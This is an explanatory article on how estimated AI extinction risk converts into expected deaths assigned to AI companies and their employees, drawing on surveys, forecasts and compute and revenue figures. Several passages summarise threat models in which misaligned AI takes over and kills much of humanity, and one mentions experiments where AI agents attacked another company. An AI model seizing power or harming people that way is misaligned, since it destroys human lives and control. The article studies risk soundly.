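# How AI extinction risk is divided among companies and their employees

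## The basic calculation

A handful of companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most intellectual work, and many of the people building it think it could kill everyone on Earth. They usually express this risk as a single probability for the whole industry, such as 10% within a decade. The simplest way to divide the risk is to multiply that probability by the number of people alive, which gives the expected number of deaths, and then assign a share of those deaths to each company. Dividing a company's share by its number of employees gives a figure for each employee. People disagree about which numbers to use and how much blame, if any, follows from the result.

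A short version of the calculation appeared in 2024 on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, in a discussion of *The Checklist* (2024). *The Checklist*, by Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, lists what he thought a developer like Anthropic must accomplish for advanced AI to go well, and part of it concerns the welfare of AI systems. One commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, complained that Anthropic's staff seemed to find even a 1% or 5% risk of causing mass suffering among their own AIs unacceptable, and that this was the wrong thing to focus on when the whole long-term future was at stake. Another, Thomas Kwa, thought the aversion was perfectly normal. A user called Buck then said that people who object to risking harm regardless of the overall outcome should have other problems with working for Anthropic, because he suspected the company was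 "responsible for more than a million deaths of currently-alive humans in expectation".

The user is almost certainly Buck Shlegeris, who posts under the same one-word name on the related Effective Altruism Forum. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems safe, lists him as its CEO, so the claim comes from someone in the field whose job is to reduce the danger.

When another reader asked how the million deaths would come about, Shlegeris named three main routes. Anthropic could build AIs that kill billions of people while taking over. Thieves could steal its algorithmic secrets, the know-how for training better models, and other people could use them to build AIs that kill billions. Or thieves could steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which could lead to huge wars fought with AI. He didn't show how he calculated the figure, and one reply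 dismissed the point as "just the paralysis argument", the old worry that a strict rule against risking harm would forbid nearly everything. But the calculation is easy to reconstruct, and a million is a low figure by the standards of the field.

### From a probability to a number of deaths

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several meanings of "risk", two of which matter here. One is a probability, as when someone says a smoker has about a 50% risk of having their life shortened by a smoking-related disease. The other is a probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. If the measure is the number of people killed, the product is the expected number of deaths, or the number of deaths "in expectation". A 1 in 10 chance of killing one person is 0.1 expected deaths and a 1 in 50 chance is 0.02, so the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes the first as five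 times worse than the second under this rule.

It helps to keep separate words for the two. *Extinction risk* is the probability that AI leads to the death of all humans over a stated period, and *total risk* is the extinction risk from all AI developers together. *Expected deaths* are the number of people who would die in an outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability. For one company and one employee, then:

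> company's expected deaths = people alive × total risk × company's share
>
> expected deaths per employee = company's expected deaths ÷ number of employees

If the AI industry creates a 1% risk of killing all 8.3 billion people on Earth, its expected deaths are 8.3 billion × 0.01, or 83 million. A company responsible for one-fifth of that risk accounts for 16.6 million expected deaths, or 3,320 for each of its 5,000 employees. If the total risk is 10%, all three expected death counts are ten times larger.

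| | Total risk 1% | Total risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All developers together | 83 million | 830 million |
| One company with a one-fifth share | 16.6 million | 166 million |
| Each of its 5,000 employees | 3,320 | 33,200 |

Only the population is measured among these inputs. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for July 2026 as 8.30 billion. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, and using that figure would change the results by about 1%. The two values for total risk are far less certain. The higher one roughly matches the estimates of some insiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

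The one-fifth share and the 5,000 employees are illustrative. Each of five equal developers would have a one-fifth share, but no real company's share is known to be that. The headcount is realistic, since Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Dividing by headcount is odd because hiring lowers the figure per employee without reducing the danger to the world. The same filing gives a headcount of about 940 at the end of 2024. Dividing 16.6 million expected deaths among 940 employees gives about 17,700 each. With 5,300 employees, the figure would be about 3,100, a drop of more than four-fifths from hiring alone.

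The risk can also be calculated per person. A 1% total risk means that each person alive has a 1% chance of dying this way, and the company's one-fifth share is a 0.2% chance. This is equivalent to the company's 16.6 million expected deaths, though most people will find the number of deaths much more alarming. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculated the dollar value of avoiding the whole 1%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person. Avoiding the company's one-fifth share is therefore worth about $20,000 to each American.

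### Working back from a million

The formula can also be used to find the level of risk that corresponds to a million expected deaths. One million deaths divided by 8.3 billion people is about 0.00012, so Anthropic reaches a million expected deaths if it has a 0.012% chance, about 1 in 8,300, of causing everyone's death. If Anthropic's share of the total risk is one-fifth, a total risk of 0.06% would be enough.

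Someone who puts the total risk at 1% has to give Anthropic a share below about 1.2% to keep its figure under a million. At a total risk of 10%, the share would have to be below 0.12%. Both shares are hard to believe for a leading developer, if "share" means the chance that the system that causes extinction is its own. Anyone who rejects a figure of at least a million therefore has to think either that the total risk is tiny or that "share" should mean something else.

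The reverse calculation assumes that everyone dies, but Shlegeris spoke of billions of deaths in a takeover, and of wars. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what its developers wanted) would kill a large fraction of people but would probably not cause literal extinction. If a takeover killed a quarter of humanity, Anthropic would need a 0.048% chance of causing one, about 1 in 2,100, to reach a million expected deaths. A war that killed 100 million people would need a probability of 1% to contribute that many by itself. So wars matter less to the claim than takeovers do, unless they are much more probable.

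The result also depends on whether the risk is per model or per decade, and confusing the two can greatly change the answer. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) applied the same formula to a single product, OpenAI's GPT-5, before its release. With a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, the model would kill 8,000 on average, which he called "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". The risk accumulates as companies release more models. Häggström gives the example of a 2% risk that someone judges acceptable for one release and then accepts again for every later release by every developer. After 35 such releases, the probability that humanity is extinct exceeds 50%.

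### Three meanings of "share"

So far, "share" has meant a simple fraction of the total risk, but people use the word for three different quantities.

A company's *source share* is the part of the total risk that comes from its own system causing the catastrophe. If the total risk is 10% and the company's system would cause one catastrophe out of five, its source share is a fifth of the total risk, or two percentage points.

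The *difference made* is the total risk with the company present minus the total risk without it. It is not a share of the total risk. Calculating it requires estimating both totals, including the one for a hypothetical world without the company.

One can also assign shares by a rule of fairness. The industry's expected deaths could be split equally among the companies, or in proportion to what each one earned, as partners might split a joint debt. These shares assign responsibility and are not predictions of whose system will fail.

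Suppose the total risk is 10% and the company's source share is a fifth, or 166 million expected deaths. If rivals would build the same systems just as carelessly after the company closed, the total would stay at 10% and the difference made would be zero. If the company's safety research protects everyone, so that closing it would raise the total to 11%, the difference made is *minus* 83 million expected deaths. An equal split among ten developers would still assign the company 83 million.

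All of these figures can be correct at once, and much of the disagreement over whether it is wrong to work at such a company comes from people citing different ones. An Anthropic employee could, without contradiction, believe both that the company's own systems account for well over a million expected deaths and that the company saves lives on balance.

It is not clear what Shlegeris meant by "responsible for". Source share includes a takeover by an AI that Anthropic built, but not a catastrophe that follows the theft of its algorithmic secrets, because then somebody else's system kills people and Anthropic's part was to make a discovery and fail to guard it. Shlegeris also did not say whether he had subtracted the catastrophes that a rival would cause anyway if Anthropic did not exist. If he had, the million is a much bolder claim than it looks, because it means that the world would be safer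 without the company. If he had not, most people who take extinction risk seriously should find it hard to dispute.

### Expected deaths and actual deaths

Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people worldwide, by the count that Jones uses. At a total risk of 1%, the company in the worked example has 16.6 million expected deaths, more than twice as many. The comparison is misleading because the first figure counts people who died, while the second is a probability-weighted average that won't be the actual death toll.

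If the one-fifth is read as a source share, the risk can be described using 1,000 equally likely futures. In 990 of them, AI does not wipe anyone out. In 8, another developer's system kills all 8.3 billion people, and in the remaining 2, the company's system does. None of these futures has 16.6 million deaths, or an employee with 3,320 victims. Those numbers are averages over all 1,000 futures, only one of which will occur.

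For ordinary hazards, the average number of deaths is also a forecast of how many people will die. If a carmaker sells ten million cars with a fault that kills one driver in 100,000, it can expect about a hundred deaths. Those deaths happen one by one, so the carmaker can notice the fault and recall the cars. Extinction can happen at most once, so there are no repeated cases over which deaths could approach the average, and nobody would survive to learn from the first.

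People disagree about whether this should change the moral weight of the number. On a strict expected-value view it should not, because the certain death of 16.6 million people and a 0.2% chance of everyone's death are equally bad. Intuitively, people tend to treat the second as worse. *Risk Ethics* notes that people give more priority to avoiding very large accidents than the probability-weighted sum would justify, and that they worry more about plane crashes than car crashes for this reason.

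Häggström thinks his figure of 8,000 deaths deserves "very serious weight", but he will not call the release of such a model forbidden on that basis alone. His doubt is that the calculation multiplies a minute probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists have never agreed on when this is sound. The same reasoning underlies Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

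Häggström's doubt about one in a million chances hardly applies to the company in the example, whose chance of killing everyone is 0.2% or 2%, thousands of times higher. It applies more to the employee, whose figure of 3,320 expected deaths comes from a 1 in 2.5 million chance that everyone dies.

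## The figure for total risk

Doubling the total risk doubles the company's expected deaths and each employee's, so it matters what a number like "10%" refers to. The estimate that alarmed the public in September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posted it in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). His estimate is easier to use than most because he specified an event (the death of all humans) and a period (the ten years to September 2036).

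Some people in the AI industry use "p(doom)", the probability of doom, to mean the chance of literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Only an estimate of extinction alone can go straight into the formula for dividing the risk.

### What counts as doom

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. The quotation appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Elon Musk has given a 10–20% chance that "AI goes bad", according to a collection of company leaders' statements by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Neither man said how many people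 would die. Treating Amodei's 25% as the chance of extinction gives 2.1 billion expected deaths, a number he never endorsed.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

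Surveys mostly ask about something wider, an *existential catastrophe*, which means extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's future, such as lasting disempowerment. People can survive a catastrophe of that kind, so the formula needs one more term:

> expected deaths = people alive × probability of the event × fraction who die if it happens

Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Extinction contributes 25 percentage points to that average, and the other 75% of cases, in which about 35% of people die, contribute roughly 26. The estimate is this high because killing people might help an AI seize power, and an AI that didn't care about them at all would probably wipe everyone out as a by-product of industrial expansion. But an AI with all the power could probably keep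 humans alive with less than a billionth of the resources it would eventually control, so even a slight wish to do so might be enough. One reader replied that AIs had at most a 10–15% chance of caring even a little, which would push the expected share of deaths towards 100%.

On Redwood's guess, a 10% chance of takeover means a 2.5% chance of extinction and 415 million expected deaths, half as many as from a 10% chance of extinction. Redwood counts extinctions up to 300 years after the takeover, so its 2.5% is not for quite the same event as Hubinger's. Raising the fraction of humanity that dies from a quarter to all multiplies the deaths by four, but people's estimates of the probability differ by factors of hundreds, so the fraction is one of the less important inputs.

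### By when, and on what assumptions

Within days of Hubinger's post, journalists had shortened his decade. The summary at the top of Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) turned it into "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The slip looks harmless, but it more than doubles the estimate, as a standard conversion shows:

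> ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)¹⁰

Humanity has to survive each year to survive the decade, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. A constant yearly risk of 1% gives a ten-year risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and a yearly risk of 10% gives 65%. A ten-year risk of 10% corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1.05% and a risk of 4.4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would mean a yearly risk of 2.4% and a ten-year risk of about 22%.

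The formula assumes the same risk every year, which is doubtful for AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff distinguishes yearly risks from the risk of a one-time event, such as the arrival of the first superhuman AI. If the danger comes from one event, the ten-year risk is the chance that the event happens within ten years multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone. A 50% chance of superhuman AI within ten years and a 20% chance that it is fatal also give a ten-year risk of 10%, but the risk might be close to zero for six years and much higher in the seventh.

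An estimate that runs to 2100 includes catastrophes in the 2090s, which would mostly kill people who aren't born yet. Multiplying it by today's population of 8.3 billion gives about the right number of deaths, but Shlegeris was counting only deaths of people now alive.

Many estimates also depend on a condition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Axios quotes him as saying that "most people could die" if that happens. To estimate total risk, he would also have to say how likely it is that someone will build superintelligence without that alignment.

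For the newest large set of forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026, for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios. If AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the medians are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. A forecaster who accepted both figures for 2100, thought the scenarios equally likely and ruled out anything in between would put the overall risk by 2100 at 6%.

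Some of these forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates therefore depend partly on rules that force the companies to change course. A company that cited those estimates to argue against regulation would be opposing something the estimates depend on.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. About half of them, 1,321, estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Two variants of the question, put to other respondents, had medians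 of 5% and 10%.

*Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) reproduces a later survey, from December 2024, in which researchers' median estimate for the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the answers were at 1% or below, and a quarter were at 25% or above. The rise from 5% is consistent with the speed of AI progress between the surveys, but different wording or a different sample could also explain it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result is a fair sign of worry, but it isn't a probability that can be multiplied by a population.

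In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among the AI experts who took part was 3%. Hubinger's 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' figure, even though his covers ten years and theirs covers nearly eighty. Spread evenly over that period, their figure comes to about 0.05% per decade, roughly 1/200 of his.

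*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives higher percentages, but these are the chances that each kind of AI risk will cause catastrophic harm over the next five years. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. It covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those in his or her own field, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of being catastrophic. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to about 12% in a scenario with cost-effective precautions.

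In this study, "catastrophic" means at least a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Multiplying 21.5% by the world's population, which gives 1.8 billion deaths, is therefore badly wrong. A 21.5% chance of exactly a million deaths is 215,000 expected deaths, and a financial crash that killed nobody would also qualify. Adding up the 24 percentages would be wrong too, because the same disaster could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

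With today's population throughout, the estimates convert as follows.

| Who | Probability | Event | Period | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | everyone dies | ten years | over 830 million |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid, 2026 | 10% | over a tenth of people die | by 2100 | at least 83 million |
| AI experts, if progress is slow, 2026 | 2% | over a tenth of people die | by 2100 | at least 17 million |
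| Delphi experts on dangerous capabilities, 2025 | 21.5% | a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or similar | five years | no minimum |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | extinction or severe disempowerment | no limit | at most 415 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | everyone dies | by 2100 | 32 million |

### The case for a figure near zero

Some well-informed people think these figures are far too high. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport disputes the first step, the arrival of superintelligence, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or even whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. The companies answer that their models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves, which Newport regards as a rhetorical crutch that futurists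 have used since the 1960s. He does think the companies are dangerous. He calls the experiments in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, reckless, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Newport is right that the companies have no finished design for superintelligence, but this would have to be very strong evidence against anyone building it to bring the total risk close to zero. Suppose that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is then under 0.06%, the level at which a company with a one-fifth share reaches a million expected deaths, only if the chance of anyone building superintelligence in the period is under 0.3%. That requires extreme confidence that nobody will invent it, at a time when AI is increasingly speeding up AI research. Someone could also arrive at a total risk that low by thinking superintelligence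 is fairly likely but almost certainly controllable, which is a different argument from Newport's.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs AMI Labs, has called the idea of existential risk from AI "complete B.S." In 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, he argued that worrying about superintelligence was premature until someone had at least some idea of how to design a machine smarter than a house cat. That argument looks weaker now that AI systems solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, though LeCun was asking for a design rather than achievements. More recently he has said that doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust, without giving a number for either.

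A total risk "near zero" can still mean a lot of expected deaths. At 0.01%, the industry accounts for 830,000 expected deaths, the company with a one-fifth share for 166,000, and each of its 5,000 employees for 33. At one in a million, each employee accounts for a third of a death. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% gives the company 6.3 million expected deaths, which is well above Shlegeris's million and so doesn't refute him. To get below his figure, the total risk would have to be much lower than the typical superforecaster's estimate, or the company's share would have to be a good deal smaller than a fifth.

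### Combining estimates that disagree

Nobody outside the field can check which of these people is right, so the obvious approach is to average their answers. The choice of average affects the result more than one might expect.

If five forecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 16.2%. These happen to match the median and mean in the 2023 survey. With 8.3 billion people, the median gives 415 million expected deaths and the mean gives 1.35 billion. The last forecaster accounts for four-fifths of the mean. If that person had said 99%, the mean would be 23% and the median would still be 5%. Without that person, the mean would be 4%.

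The mean is the right average for calculating expected deaths if each forecaster is equally likely to have the right probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who tried to resolve their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose there are 2,000 possible futures, and the concerned group's probability is correct in half of them and the sceptics' in the other half. The first thousand would contain 200 catastrophes and the second thousand about one. The overall risk would be about 201 in 2,000, or 10%, which is the mean of the two groups' probabilities.

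The sceptics can barely change this result by lowering their own estimate. If they lowered it to one in a million, the mean would still be 10%, whereas the concerned group could halve the mean by lowering its estimate to 10%. To reduce the expected deaths, a sceptic has to persuade people that the high estimates are mistaken, or at least deserve less weight.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for two estimates is the square root of their product and here is 1.5%. It suits someone who thinks both groups are misreading the same evidence, with one estimate too high and the other too low by about the same factor. Freitas-Groff reports both means for how often species die out after a much more capable species appears. The arithmetic mean, 6.69%, is nearly thirteen times the geometric mean, 0.524%.

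In the survey of researchers, the middle 90% of the 1,321 estimates of the chance of catastrophe ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). If every such catastrophe meant extinction, each employee's share in the worked example would be 16,600 expected deaths using the median estimate and about 54,000 using the mean.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

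An airline's safety record is a count of crashes and flights, but there is no such count for AI extinction. Shendruk mainly objects that "10%" sounds like a statistic when no data support it. Hinton more or less agrees, saying that anybody who gives such a probability, himself included, is "just making a wild guess".

Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk from the closest things that people can count: the fate of large animals after humans arrived, dangerous inventions, and product recalls. Depending on the comparison and the method of averaging, the chance of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The inventions show why the range is so wide, since the result depends mostly on which ones count as threatening. One standard rule estimates the chance of an event that has never happened as 0.5 divided by one more than the number of trials. Counting 81 threatening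 inventions in history, none of which wiped us out, gives 0.5 ÷ 82, or 0.6%, while counting only seven gives 6%.

Small changes in wording also change people's estimates. In 2022, AI researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI, although the second event is part of the first and can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the medians are not very precise measurements. Grace and colleagues cite a far larger effect, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events.

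Estimates also depend on who answers. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to work on AI safety, attend events about it and fill in surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard debate gave a median answer of around 50% to a version of the researchers' question, ten times the researchers' answer. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but most of the gap probably reflects who chose to come. The Delphi study had a milder version of the same problem, because experts could nominate themselves.

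This objection applies less to the 2023 survey of researchers than people tend to assume. Only 15% of those invited took part, but the organisers paid them, told them little about the content beforehand, and found no sign of a large bias when they checked for one. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample was not made up mainly of activists. It is unclear whether respondents knew enough to have a useful opinion.

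Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says that senior employees at AI developers are more worried than junior ones. This may be because they know more, or because worried people joined early and stayed, which would be another selection effect. In the 2023 survey, researchers' seniority made little difference to their estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

Track records have not yet settled whom to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and domain experts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, and finds them about equally accurate overall. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with much closer agreement than among humans. That doesn't help either, because the models were probably repeating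 what people, including the experts in these surveys, had already written.

These doubts rule out some uses of the numbers but not others. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers points out that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value would save only 830,000. No survey can detect a change of 0.1 percentage points, so an employee cannot use one to tell whether a year's work has helped. The surveys can still inform a judgement about whether the danger is worth taking seriously. Even Freitas-Groff's lowest figure, 1 in 10,000, gives 33 expected deaths for each employee in the worked example, and the highest, 1 in 6, gives about 55,000.

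## Dividing the risk by size or by likely source

A total risk of 10% means 830 million expected deaths, and several rules can divide them among companies so that the shares add up to the total. The crudest is an equal split, which gives each of five developers 2 percentage points of risk and 166 million expected deaths, as in the worked example. This rule needs only a list of developers, but the result depends entirely on who is on the list. Adding a sixth company lowers each share to 138 million, even if the new company has forty employees and no prospect of building anything dangerous. If one of the original five instead split into two firms, their combined share of the risk would be a third, up from a fifth before the split.

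### Splitting by size

Weighting companies by size avoids the worst of this. Computing power ("compute") is a natural measure of size, because developers need vast amounts of it to train and run their models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Dividing a 10% total risk in proportion to the central estimates gives the following.

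| Developer | Compute (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 236 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 214 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 161 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 135 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 83 million |

Anthropic's share is close to a fifth, but the estimate of its compute ranges from 842,000 to 1,717,000 chips. With the other four companies at their central estimates, its share could be from 15% to 26%.

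The five companies are also only part of the industry. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the researchers started with American developers largely because they know that industry better. Adding Chinese developers would lower every share in the table. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs, so dividing by all of it would lower the shares much further and assign more than half of the extinction risk to organisations that aren't trying to build superhuman AI.

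A company's total compute also includes what it uses to serve its products. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve its products to about a billion people. The second half reflects ChatGPT's popularity more than the chance that OpenAI invents something deadly.

Dividing the risk by money gives quite different results. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, and Anthropic's was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was ahead, with $17 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Their spending is closer. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in that quarter,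 or close to $40 billion a year, while OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. If these two were the only developers, Anthropic's share of the total risk under each measure would be as follows.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13 billion | 26% |
| Compute, December 2025 | 1.19 million chips | 1.74 million chips | 41% |
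| Spending on compute, 2026 | $40 billion (third-quarter rate) | $50 billion (planned) | 44% |
| Equal split | | | 50% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | 63% |

The 44% is too high for 2026 as a whole, because Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and was lower in the earlier quarters. The 63% is also too high, because Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its own cut (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Neither correction comes close to explaining the jump from 26% to 63%, which came from a boom in programming tools. It is hard to believe that demand for Claude Code more than doubled Anthropic's part in any future extinction.

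Revenue is a poor guide to danger in other ways. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If these eight were the only developers, dividing the risk by revenue would give each Chinese company about 1.5% on average. Yet the best model with freely downloadable weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is only six or seven months behind the leading closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. A price cut would also lower a company's share, even if more people used the same model as a result.

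Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's first investors, thinks revenue is the wrong way to judge which AI company is ahead. He prefers to count tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and says OpenAI's low prices are increasing its share of them. Dividing extinction risk by tokens instead of revenue would therefore assign more of the expected deaths to OpenAI.

A split by size can account for safety by weighting each company's spending by the harm it does per dollar. Suppose OpenAI does 100 units of harm per dollar and Anthropic, being somewhat more careful, does 75. Anthropic's $40 billion then counts as 3,000 and OpenAI's $50 billion as 5,000, which lowers Anthropic's share from 44% to 37.5%. Nobody has measured harm per dollar, and informed guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The method is also unfair to small companies if part of the harm comes from adding one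 more competitor to the race, because that harm is spread over fewer dollars. Someone who thinks a company does more good than harm has to give it a negative score, and the scores then no longer work as shares of the risk.

### Splitting by likely source

The source share, the part of the total risk in which a company's own system causes the catastrophe, takes danger into account directly. Suppose that the first system capable of killing everyone decides the matter, so that either its builder keeps it under control or everyone dies. Then:

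> total risk = sum over all companies of (chance that the company is first to build the dangerous system × chance of catastrophe if it is)

Each product in the sum is one company's source share. In this example the five companies differ in both respects.

| Company | Chance of being first | Chance of catastrophe if first | Source share | Part of the total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
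| A | 30% | 10% | 3.0 points | 30% | 249 million |
| B | 30% | 12% | 3.6 points | 36% | 299 million |
| C | 20% | 6% | 1.2 points | 12% | 100 million |
| D | 10% | 10% | 1.0 points | 10% | 83 million |
| E | 10% | 12% | 1.2 points | 12% | 100 million |
| Total | 100% | | 10.0 points | 100% | 830 million |

Company C has a fifth of the chance of being first but only 12% of the risk when it is divided by likely source, because C's system would be about half as dangerous as most of the others. Company E has the same share because it is half as likely as C to be first, but its system would be twice as dangerous. With 5,000 employees, C would have about 19,900 expected deaths per employee, compared with 33,200 under an equal split.

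C's lower figure depends entirely on the 6%. Compute or spending may give a rough idea of which company will be first, but there is hardly any evidence about how safe each company's future system would be. C's own staff are likely to be the most optimistic judges of that. If C is no safer than A, its source share is 2 points, the total risk is 10.8%, and C accounts for 18.5% of it.

The chances of being first add up to 100%, so the example also assumes that somebody builds the dangerous system within the period. If the chance of that is only 60%, every source share falls by two-fifths and the total risk is 6%.

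A bigger weakness is the assumption that only the first system matters. If rivals are six months behind, people might survive A's system and then be killed by D's. Suppose that whenever the first system proves safe, there is still a 5% chance that a later one kills everyone. That adds 90% × 5%, or 4.5 percentage points, raising the total risk from 10% to 14.5%. The formula doesn't assign those extra points to anyone. They could be assigned to whoever builds the later system, or partly to the first company for showing that such a system was possible.

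### Several dangerous systems at once

Another model drops the race and treats each company as a separate hazard, like five chemical plants in the same valley. If each company has its own probability p of causing extinction, and the hazards are independent, humanity survives only if it survives all five:

> total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

For five equal companies and a total risk of 10%, each company's risk p is 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or 2.09%. Five times 2.09% is about 10.4%, which is more than the total. The excess comes from futures in which two or more systems would each have been fatal. The sum counts such a future once for each of those systems, although extinction can happen only once. In expected deaths, each company accounts for 173 million. These figures add up to 865 million, which is 35 million more than the figure for the industry as a whole.

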